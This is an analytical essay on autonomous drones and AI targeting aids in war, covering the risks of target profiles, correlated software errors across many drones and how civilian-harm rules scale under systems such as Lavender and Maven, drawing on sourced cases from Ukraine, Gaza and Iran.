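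Surrender is one example. The law forbids attacks on fighters who have surrendered, but they can signal surrender in many ways, such as raising their hands, waving a shirt, climbing out of a tank or walking towards the other side without their weapons. Engineers could train a classifier on some of these signs, but a list won't cover them all, and a tank looks the same after its crew has surrendered.

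The law also protects fighters who are too badly wounded to keep fighting. A soldier lying still in a field may be wounded, asleep, hiding or taking aim. A person watching from above might wait a few minutes to find out. Programmers could make a drone wait too, but they would have to specify what it should wait for, and waiting would drain its battery.

A building's use can change while it looks the same. A school can become a lawful target if troops sleep in it, and it stops being one when they leave and the pupils return. The commander would learn of the change from a report or an informant and could call off a piloted attack, but a drone without a radio keeps the target description it had at launch.

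Civilians may also arrive after launch. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres during a ten-minute flight, so a family can drive into an area that was empty when the drone took off. The target may still be lawful, while the expected civilian harm has become excessive. Software can include a partial safeguard, such as a rule against striking when the camera detects a person within 50 metres of the target. That rule needs a second classifier, which will miss some people too, and the camera cannot show who is indoors. The rule also applies equally to a lone truck and a missile launcher about to fire on a town, although proportionality depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

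A pilot can't see through roofs either, but can use information that nobody thought of before the flight.

### The Bakhmut test and the V2U

The broadest target profile covers anything in an area. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports a New Scientist interview in which Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described something close to that. He said that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a single battlefield test two years earlier.

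*Ukraine's AI drones entered 'Terminator mode' and killed Russian soldiers*, a news story that draws on the same interview, reports that ten drones with no connection to an operator flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Their makers or users had programmed them to cover three to five kilometres in about ten minutes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that at least two soldiers died, and quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

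This account comes only from Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes drones, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. McAuliffe's doubt in Salon is also relevant, because if operators programmed the attack in advance, the software may not have chosen any targets. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the person who chose the area made nearly every important decision. Software may have located the soldiers there, but anyone who expects everything in the area to die has already decided what happens to the wounded and to those trying to surrender.

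Russia's V2U appears to depend more on what its camera recognises. Ukrainian military intelligence says the drone also navigates by camera, comparing live pictures with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

The drone must therefore work out both where it is and what it is looking at. If a V2U correctly recognises a military truck but has drifted over the wrong valley, it may attack in a place that nobody approved. V2Us also use a colour-coded order of attack, which requires a ranking of targets, so people must have given them priorities as well as categories. Public descriptions of the recovered hardware give more detail on how the drone can choose targets than on what it has chosen in combat.

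Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser and radio specialist, says in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* that Russia uses the V2U to train its neural network, the kind of software the classifier runs on. He had seen some V2Us with only a camera and a computer, and no control antenna. He then found the same setup in a Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone that Russia mass-produces.

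### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, about six Molniya drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Russian operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. As one drone approached, its software chose an exact target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone instead crashed into the wall of a block of flats and blew up close to where people were sheltering. Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

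This account comes mainly from Kramer, who investigated the strike for The New York Times. Most later reports repeat his findings. He relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna could be following a preset route, so the missing antennas prove little by themselves.

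The onboard computer is better evidence. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said its contents were not encrypted, so specialists could read them. The specialists found terrain images for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of objects the drone's makers had trained it to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

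Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia identified as its own. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. It is well established that Russia has put such computers into drones of this kind, but the claims about this drone's code rest on the word of Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them. Their account is detailed and fits the hardware, though Ukraine has an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

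Specialists who accept the evidence still disagree about how much the software chose. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS describes the strike as the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. On this reading, people supplied a place and a category, and the software made the final selection. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But McAuliffe writes in Salon that people had already selected the petrol station and the software picked only the final aim point. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, whom Kramer quotes, also describes the drone as less independent, calling it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

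Both readings fit the same events, but they differ on whether "the target" means the station or the tank. One way to decide between them would be to find out what the drone would have done at a station without propane tanks. If it would have searched for tanks elsewhere in the city, Bondar's reading is better, because the operators had chosen only a category and a starting point. If it would have dived at the station anyway, McAuliffe's is closer to the truth.

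Either way, the software had far fewer targets to choose from than a drone sent to hunt along a front, because a petrol station has only a few tanks. An explosion at any of them would endanger roughly the same drivers, staff and neighbours, so the choice that mattered most to those people was the operators' decision to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres, and that nobody knows why. If they are right, the classifier accurately carried out a dangerous intention. A later section discusses who can be held legally responsible.

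The drone missed its target, so the choice of target doesn't explain the deaths. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to get around a building near the station. There is no evidence that its software mistook an apartment wall for a propane tank. Even a perfect classifier would not have changed the drone's course, and a piloted drone can also hit a wall.

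The machine therefore did not choose to kill these three people, but its autonomy still affected the outcome. Because the drone had no radio link, nobody could see the people sheltering or try to turn it away. The plan was dangerous even without the navigation fault, since a hit on the tanks might have killed more people than the miss did.

The weapon has since become more common. In late October, Beskrestnov said that Ukraine was detecting dozens of such Molniyas every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Three dozen a day would come to about 13,000 a year. That is still a tiny share of the millions of drones in the war, but far too many to call an isolated test. A software fault that affected them all could do much more damage than the same fault in six drones, as the next section discusses.

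### When a profile does better than a tired pilot

Some experts think weapons should be required to carry this kind of software. Kramer reports their argument that an AI-guided weapon, unlike an artillery shell or an unguided bomb, can at least examine what it is about to hit. The argument is fairly easy to accept when the alternative really is a shell, but it is weaker when the alternative is a drone flown by a crew, who can also look at the target.

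But suppose a pilot is so tired that he notices only 80 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 4 per cent of civilian ones for military. In the area with 20 military vehicles among 1,000, he would select 16 correctly and 39 wrongly, while the software at its medium threshold would select 19 correctly and 20 wrongly. Where half of the 1,000 are military, he would select 400 correctly and 20 wrongly, and the software 475 correctly and 10 wrongly. The software does better in both places, but these rates are invented. To compare real software with real crews, an army would have to test both on the same scenes, with the crews as tired as they are at the front.

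The software recognises vehicles better than a tired pilot does, even when civilians are nearby. An area without civilians helps because it removes many of the judgements that people can't write into a profile but that even a tired pilot might still make, such as weighing the risk to a passing family.

Under fairly strict conditions, a profile can therefore express an intention more faithfully than a pilot can. The object's appearance must be enough to make it a lawful target, as with a missile launcher. The person must want to hit any object of that kind, whatever it is doing. The surroundings must resemble those in which engineers trained and tested the classifier, and civilians must be unable to enter the area until the drone's flight is over. Surrender and injury remain a problem wherever there are soldiers, so the case for using a profile is strongest for equipment that nobody is using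 or standing beside. Limits on area and time can help create these conditions (see the section on human control).

Ukraine says it has used autonomous drones in roughly this way. In Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, a Ukrainian news report, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that the drones Ukraine tested in occupied Crimea attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. This claim comes from the side that launched the drones, which can't easily inspect the results in occupied territory.

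Fuel stores are also less clearly military targets than missile launchers. A classifier trained on the appearance of fuel tanks may match those at a petrol station just as readily as those at an army depot, so the person who chooses the area has to know which is there.

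## How one error spreads across many drones

A classifier that can't tell the fuel tanks at a petrol station from those at an army depot will make that mistake in every drone that carries it. This is a shared error, a fault with one cause that affects many drones at once. A tired pilot may also confuse the tanks, but that is a separate mistake, and the pilot of the next drone may well not make it.

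Shared errors are dangerous because they happen at the same time, and because many more wrong strikes may follow before anyone can stop the drones. They aren't necessarily more common than separate errors.

### Why the average hides the danger

Suppose that *N* drones each have a probability *p* of making a wrong strike. The expected number of wrong strikes is *Np*, whether or not the errors are related. The spread around that average depends on the correlation *r*, which is 0 if one drone's error has nothing to do with another's and 1 if either all the drones err or none does. The variance is:

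*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The part before the square bracket is the variance for drones that err independently. The bracket accounts for the *N* − 1 other drones that may err along with each drone. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average.

If 100 drones each have a 2 per cent chance of error, the average is two wrong strikes per launch, whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is 0, the standard deviation is 1.4, and ten or more wrong strikes would happen about once in 29,000 launches. If *r* is 1, all 100 drones err in 2 per cent of launches and none err in the rest.

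Real forces fall in between, because some faults affect every drone and others only one. In this example, *r* is close to the share of the risk that comes from shared faults.

| Share of the risk from a fault that affects every drone | Correlation | Average wrong strikes | Standard deviation | Chance that all 100 err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | Practically zero |
| About a tenth | 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.2% |
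| About half | 0.5 | 2 | 9.9 | 1% |
| All | 1 | 2 | 14 | 2% |

*Illustrative numbers for 100 drones with an error probability of 2 per cent.*

When drones err independently, the share that err becomes more predictable as the force grows. With 10,000 drones, each with a 2 per cent chance of error, a commander can expect about 200 wrong strikes, give or take 14. If the errors are fully shared, there is still a 2 per cent chance that every drone errs, however large the force, and with 10,000 drones that would mean 10,000 wrong strikes.

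A good record is also less reassuring when drones can all fail together. If an army launches 100 drones a day, with a new 2 per cent chance each day that all of them strike the wrong target, it has a better than even chance of getting through a month without a wrong strike. If each drone instead erred independently at the same rate, the army would see about 60 wrong strikes in that month, and its commanders would know they had a problem.

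### How long an error runs

The harm from a shared error also depends on how long the drones keep striking. The number of wrong strikes before a halt is:

strike rate × share of strikes that are wrong × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a group of drones makes six strikes a minute and half of them are wrong. If the supervisors take three minutes to notice, one to decide to stop the strikes and one to get the order through, the fault continues for five minutes and causes 6 × 0.5 × 5 = 15 wrong strikes. Noticing in one minute would reduce that to nine.

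Without a radio link, a supervisor can't stop the drones, so noticing an error sooner doesn't help the victims. The drones carry on until they have used their munitions, run out of power or reached a limit set before launch. If 40 single-use drones share a fault that makes half of their strikes wrong, they will make about 20 wrong strikes even if the supervisor spots the problem after ten seconds.

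Any preset limit must also work without communication. A rule to stop after ten strikes fails if the drones can't find out how many strikes the others have made, but each drone can follow an expiry time on its own. A commander can also launch in waves, sending ten drones and checking the results through another drone's camera before sending the next ten. This caps the first wave's errors at ten, but the attacker loses surprise and the enemy has time to move.

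A fault can also spread across successive launches of single-use drones while it goes undetected. If Russia launched three dozen Molniyas a day near Zaporizhzhia and took three days to learn of a fault in their software, 108 drones would fly with it.

### What drones have in common

Drones that look quite different may carry the same software. According to The Straits Times, the American firm Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of Skynode kits, which add autonomous navigation, target lock and swarming to a drone. This isn't evidence that the kits are faulty, but if an army fitted the same kit to drones from ten makers, any error in the kit's software would be present in all of them.

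Machines that run the same software can all fail at the same moment. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) describes how eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everybody knew where the date line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

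Software errors are hard to remove completely. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even the lowest of those rates would leave more than 2,000 errors. Most might be harmless, but every aircraft with the same version of the software would have all of them.

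A wrong map or a false report can affect drones that have no software in common. If an intelligence officer marks a village as evacuated when it isn't, the mistake affects every drone sent there. Piloted drones would go there too, but a pilot who saw washing on a line might question whether the village was empty.

Unfamiliar conditions cause errors that are just as widespread, since a change such as the first snow of winter affects all the drones in a sector. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argued in April 2026 that a targeting model used far from the landscape in its training images will be confident as well as wrong. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks were shown images that looked like static to a person and identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A high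 confidence threshold won't stop a strike if the software assigns that much confidence to a wrong identification.

An enemy can exploit a shared weakness on purpose, by tampering with software, sending false signals or taking advantage of the drones' predictable behaviour. If all the drones react in the same way, the enemy has to find only one weakness. A commander who relied on the 2 per cent figure in the earlier example would then be misled, because the failure would no longer be random and the enemy would try to choose when it happened.

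Drones can also pass errors to one another. When a V2U loses sight of the drone ahead, it moves up the order of attack, and the drones following it move up too. Suppose ten drones fly at ten targets, and each of the nine followers has a 5 per cent chance of losing sight of the drone ahead, perhaps in smoke. If only the drones that lost sight moved up, an average of 0.45 drones per attack would be out of place. If every drone behind them moves up as well, the average is about two.

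After one such break, two drones dive at the same target and the last target gets none. Often this only wastes a drone, but a commander who accepted the risk of one explosion beside a house may get two. The correlation formula understates this kind of fault because it keeps the average fixed, and drones that copy each other's mistakes raise the average.

### Scharre's argument about operational risk

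Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do while failing, before a person corrects it. He compares four radar-hunting weapons and supposes that they all use the same sensor and share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM is a missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy, a loitering munition, is more likely to find one because it searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one thing. Two hypothetical drones carry several missiles each and return to base. If a person must approve each target, that person can stop the attacks once the drone starts picking wrong ones, but a drone that needs no approval might roam for 8 to 24 hours and fire everything it carries.

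A person who approves each target may still approve a wrong one, as American Patriot missile crews did in 2003 (see the section on automation bias). But Scharre argues that people can stop after the first mistakes, and that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to err in precisely the same way, because different people may reach very different conclusions in the same situation. People therefore have a low *r* in the formula.

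He adds the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw. The tsunami of 2011 knocked out 12 of the Fukushima nuclear plant's 13 backup generators because they stood on low ground behind the same flood walls.

Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and his worst case was a large drone with many missiles. Most of the weapons that have appeared since are small and carry one warhead, so each can make at most one wrong strike. This makes the damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together, which is his other measure, more relevant. A hundred single-use drones with the same fault can do as much harm as one large drone that fires a hundred times, and in less time.

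Scharre also accepts that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons under human control. Suppose people make three wrong strikes in every hundred, each independently, while software has a 1 per cent chance of getting all hundred wrong. The software makes a third as many wrong strikes on average, so it is the better choice for someone who wants only to minimise their total number over a long war. But someone who thinks a hundred wrong strikes in an afternoon are much worse than a hundred over several years, because they could destroy a friendly unit or start another war, may prefer the people. Scharre shows why an army should consider the worst outcome as well as the average, but he doesn't say how much extra harm it should accept on average to avoid that outcome.

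### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The record of a 2012 stock-market failure fully traces a fault from its cause to its final cost, which public accounts of autonomous weapons do not do. Knight Capital, an American broker, used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the failure and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

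In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function was also broken. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped it from sending orders after a customer's request was complete, and had not retested the function.

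When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly while the eighth sent orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 for each order, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails about the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. Senior staff then saw unusual positions building up at the opening. Knight spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected. At the average rate of almost 90,000 trades a minute, disconnecting it after five minutes would have prevented nearly nine-tenths of the trades. Staff could have done that without understanding the fault, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do it.

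Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but no automatic control enforced it, and the firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

Staff then spread the fault while trying to repair it. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which began to run the old function too, so the fault now affected all eight servers instead of one.

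The comparison with Knight exaggerates how fast a drone fault could grow, because no army has four million munitions in the air and a drone needs minutes to reach its target. But Knight's fault was easier to stop, because its staff had a working connection to every server, could have cut it at any time, and faced no jamming.

### The US Navy's drone boats

The closest military case involves drone boats. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 of them using Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) made the incident public. According to Law in Action's critical blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them to shore. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril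 Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the newspaper's findings, puts the number that idled at more than a dozen.

So many boats stopping at once looks like a shared error, but these accounts don't establish whether it began with a software bug, a bad instruction or a mistake by the people preparing the launch. Navy personnel complained in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Semafor, Anduril defends its test failures in general as trial and error.

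The boats stopped and idled, which is fairly safe for unarmed boats in a test area. A small aircraft can't idle in the air. Its designers have to decide whether it should land, turn back, crash somewhere empty or carry on when its instructions make no sense, and a hundred drones may all do whatever they choose at the same time.

Reuters reported two more accidents that summer, each of which began with one boat. During a test off California in July, a drone boat stalled, and another from a rival maker hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.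 The Navy and both makers declined to comment.

These two accidents show how a fault could enter a whole fleet, though they don't demonstrate that one did. Procurement records indicated that BlackSea, which made the boat under tow, was producing dozens of boats a month, so a flaw in the connection between a boat and its software could be in many of them before anyone traced it.

### When two automated forces meet

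An error may also spread to the other side. Scharre points out that launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force, because nobody can get the weapon back. A drone that returns to base, however, can patrol a tense border before any fighting has begun. If it can also attack without approval, people have in effect handed it the decision to start hostilities. This can go wrong even when its classifier works, because the drone may correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it while its government is trying to avoid a war.

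A mistaken strike can set off a growing exchange if each strike provokes, on average, more than one automatic strike in return. To use invented figures, if the average is 0.5, one mistaken strike leads to two strikes in all, counting the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), and the exchange dies out. If the average is 1.5 and each round takes a minute, the two sides make about 170 strikes within ten minutes, perhaps before either government has worked out who fired first. The total stops growing when munitions run out, but two forces with quick automatic responses could still be more dangerous together than either is alone.

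Scharre's example of such a loop is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. The SEC initially attributed the crash to an automated program that sold a large holding unusually fast and to high-frequency trading programs that reacted to it. Other researchers dispute this, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, but the analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly (more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015), but opposing armies have no regulator that can halt them both.

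Nuclear warning systems include people, who can decline to act on an alert. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. Satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Petrov considered whether an enemy would plausibly attack this way, which the warning system was not designed to do. His decision shows what a person can contribute, though it doesn't prove that people usually judge well under such pressure.

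*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. The players commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and sometimes changed the systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines may be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate. One wargame can show how a crisis might escalate, but not how likely that is.

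More recent arguments support the same conclusion but add little data. ARI argues that the risk of unintended escalation is highest when communications fail, because nobody can recall the weapons, and that this is also when armies have most reason to want autonomy. The reasoning is reasonable, but the war in Ukraine, which supplies most of the combat evidence on autonomous drones, can't really test it, because a mistaken strike there adds to a war that has already started. The risk is greater along a quiet border where both sides keep armed drones on patrol, and greatest if both let the drones return fire without human approval.

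### Repairs spread too, and so do human mistakes

The features that spread an error can also spread its correction. If engineers find that a classifier mistakes grain trailers for rocket launchers, one update can fix every drone that receives it. If pilots made the same mistake, an army would have to retrain them one by one, and some would forget the training. This may be a large advantage in a long war, because software errors can become rarer with each update, while new pilots keep making the old mistakes.

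Someone has to learn of the fault first, though, which is harder if the drones have no radios. The correction also has to be right. Knight's attempted repair made its losses worse. Its managers had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its systems kept using test data after the market opened and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to stop that fault from recurring, but didn't ask whether it could prevent erroneous orders from its other systems.

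An army can limit how far bad software and bad repairs spread by running different versions on different drones. Suppose that half of 100 drones carry one classifier and half another, and that each classifier has its own 2 per cent chance of failing in all 50 drones that use it. The average is still two wrong strikes. The chance that all 100 drones fail falls from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, but the chance that 50 fail is now almost 4 per cent. Failures would happen about twice as often, but nearly all would involve half as many drones. But if engineers trained both classifiers on the same summer photographs, both might fail in the first snow.

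Human errors aren't as independent as Scharre's argument suggests, either. A headquarters can send the same wrong coordinates to ten crews. Soldiers who have heard that the enemy travels in white vans may all start to see enemies in white vans, and panic can spread through a unit within minutes. Crews who trained together may share a blind spot, as the Patriot crews did when they trusted their system too readily. *r* is lower for people than for identical software, but it isn't zero, and it may be quite high in a frightened unit.

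Scharre answers that people can disregard an order that makes no sense, such as one to attack their own base. That protects against a wrong order only if crews can see that it is wrong and are willing to say so. An order to attack a village that fighters left an hour ago would look sensible to most crews.

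## Orders and standing rules when no soldier carries them out

In a large war, commanders rely on standing rules instead of writing a separate order for every village. These rules cover what their forces may attack, how certain an identification must be and how many civilian deaths an attack may cause. Crews apply them unevenly. One crew stays far below a limit of five civilian deaths, while another goes right up to it. Software applies the limit the same way every time, so whoever sets it decides many cases at once, usually without having seen any of them.

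### When the rule stays the same and the strikes multiply

Suppose a commander permits any strike that staff expect to kill no more than five civilians. The staff can prepare ten strikes a day, with an average of 1.5 expected civilian deaths each, for a daily total of 15. New software then lets the same staff prepare 100 strikes a day. The rule hasn't changed and every strike complies with it, but at the same average, expected deaths rise to 150 a day.

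The staff's slowness had worked as a second limit that nobody needed to write down. A commander who was content with the rule at ten strikes a day may never have considered whether 150 deaths a day would be acceptable.

The average is also likely to rise. Staff who can prepare only ten strikes will pick the ten best targets. If they can prepare 100, they will also choose targets that matter less or are in more crowded places.

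| Limit per strike | Strikes a day | Average expected deaths per strike | Expected deaths a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 6 | 100 | 2.8 | 280 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

*Illustrative numbers.*

Raising the limit from five to six would lead to about three more deaths a day at ten strikes a day, and 30 more at 100 strikes a day. At the faster pace, cutting the limit to one saves far more people than it would have at the slower pace, but total deaths are still twice what they were when the staff worked slowly under the looser rule.

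A faster army doesn't always kill more civilians. If the enemy has only 1,000 targets, raising the pace from 10 strikes a day to 100 will destroy them in 10 days instead of 100. If each strike kills the same number of civilians on average, the total is the same. The war might even end sooner. But this holds only if the target list is fixed, and software that speeds up strikes often finds new targets as well. A faster campaign also leaves civilians less time to flee and analysts less time to correct the list.

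A fixed limit on civilian deaths also leaves out half of the proportionality test, the military advantage. A limit of five deaths is the same whether the target is a missile launcher or a single sentry.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known dispute about rules applied at this speed concerns Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli decision-support systems used in Gaza, neither of which is a drone. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, dozens in a day according to the American news site Common Dreams. Lavender proposes people it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

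In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, the army had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative, but it killed much more indiscriminately after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the American military academy at West Point, repeats the reported figures that Lavender generated at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks and that about 10 per cent were wrong.

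The officers also said the army had come to accept more civilian deaths. According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, it had once allowed none when killing a low-ranking militant. Sumability's *Israel's AI-powered targeting system under scrutiny over civilian deaths in Gaza*, a brief summary of the allegations, says the army allowed up to 20 during the war. Truthdig also reports that on several occasions the army authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians to kill a single senior commander.

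These limits are maximums, so multiplying them by the number of names doesn't give the death toll. Twenty deaths for each of 37,000 names would be 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population. That many people did not die, so the army can't have struck every name at the full limit.

The Israeli military denies that its use of AI endangers civilians. In a statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald reprinted, it said the tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", and an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The same article reports the opposing view that the military appeared to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties, and that faster targeting multiplied the effect. Both claims could be true. If better information halved the harm per strike while the number of strikes rose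 tenfold, total harm would still rise fivefold.

In a later account, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) place the fault with commanders. They write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote based on one newspaper article, so it doesn't settle the matter. If they are right, the errors followed from a rule that people had chosen and the software applied to tens of thousands of people.

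Lowering such a threshold adds names that are wrong more often than the average for the longer list. The reported figures are 37,000 names with 10 per cent wrong, or 3,700 wrong names. If a commander who wanted more targets lowered the threshold until the list doubled to 74,000 names, and 20 per cent of those were wrong, the list would contain 14,800 wrong names, four times as many as before. Of the 37,000 added names, 11,100, or 30 per cent, would be wrong, so a commander who looked only at the 20 per cent average would think the extra targets were better than they were.

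Outsiders can't check how Israel set its thresholds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says nobody can fully assess the claims, including +972's, unless the military opens its systems to scrutiny. But it judges from the available evidence that the tools served speed more than accuracy.

A drone's target profile contains the same kinds of threshold as Lavender. An officer can reject a name on Lavender's list, even if the review is hurried, but once an autonomous drone without a radio has launched, nobody can reject its matches. A badly chosen threshold should therefore do more damage in drones than in software that only recommends targets, provided the drones can find as many.

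### Maven, from an exercise to Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user picks one, compares time, distance and fuel for the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same system. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

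The most quoted figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024). With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that was supported by more than 2,000 staff and that many regard as the most efficient in American history. Kahn and colleagues later described this as a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but Probasco compares staff numbers.

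The corps achieved this in exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details, so readers can't tell which measure of performance the two cells share or how either handled civilians. The result makes it credible that software can replace a great deal of clerical work. It doesn't show whether 20 people can also replace the judgement of 2,000, though many of the 2,000 probably only collected data.

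Army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a 20-person cell made them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to check whether a target meets a rule's criteria, but hardly enough to consider whether the rule makes sense in that case.

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven but does not explain how it got the earlier figure. Some of the increase may be due to the number of missiles and aircraft in place. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). Al-Monitor also reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

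If drones struck 400 targets a day from a database in which one entry in 200 was wrong, two strikes a day would, on average, hit the wrong place.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports the findings as described by officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke on condition of anonymity.

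The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite pictures show that it was walled off from the base by 2017 and had brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Human Rights Watch, citing the New York Times, likewise reports that Central Command officers used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to set the strike coordinates.

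Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials say they relied on it too much. Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Both may be right, since people can rely on software for a check it was never designed to make. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and one person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

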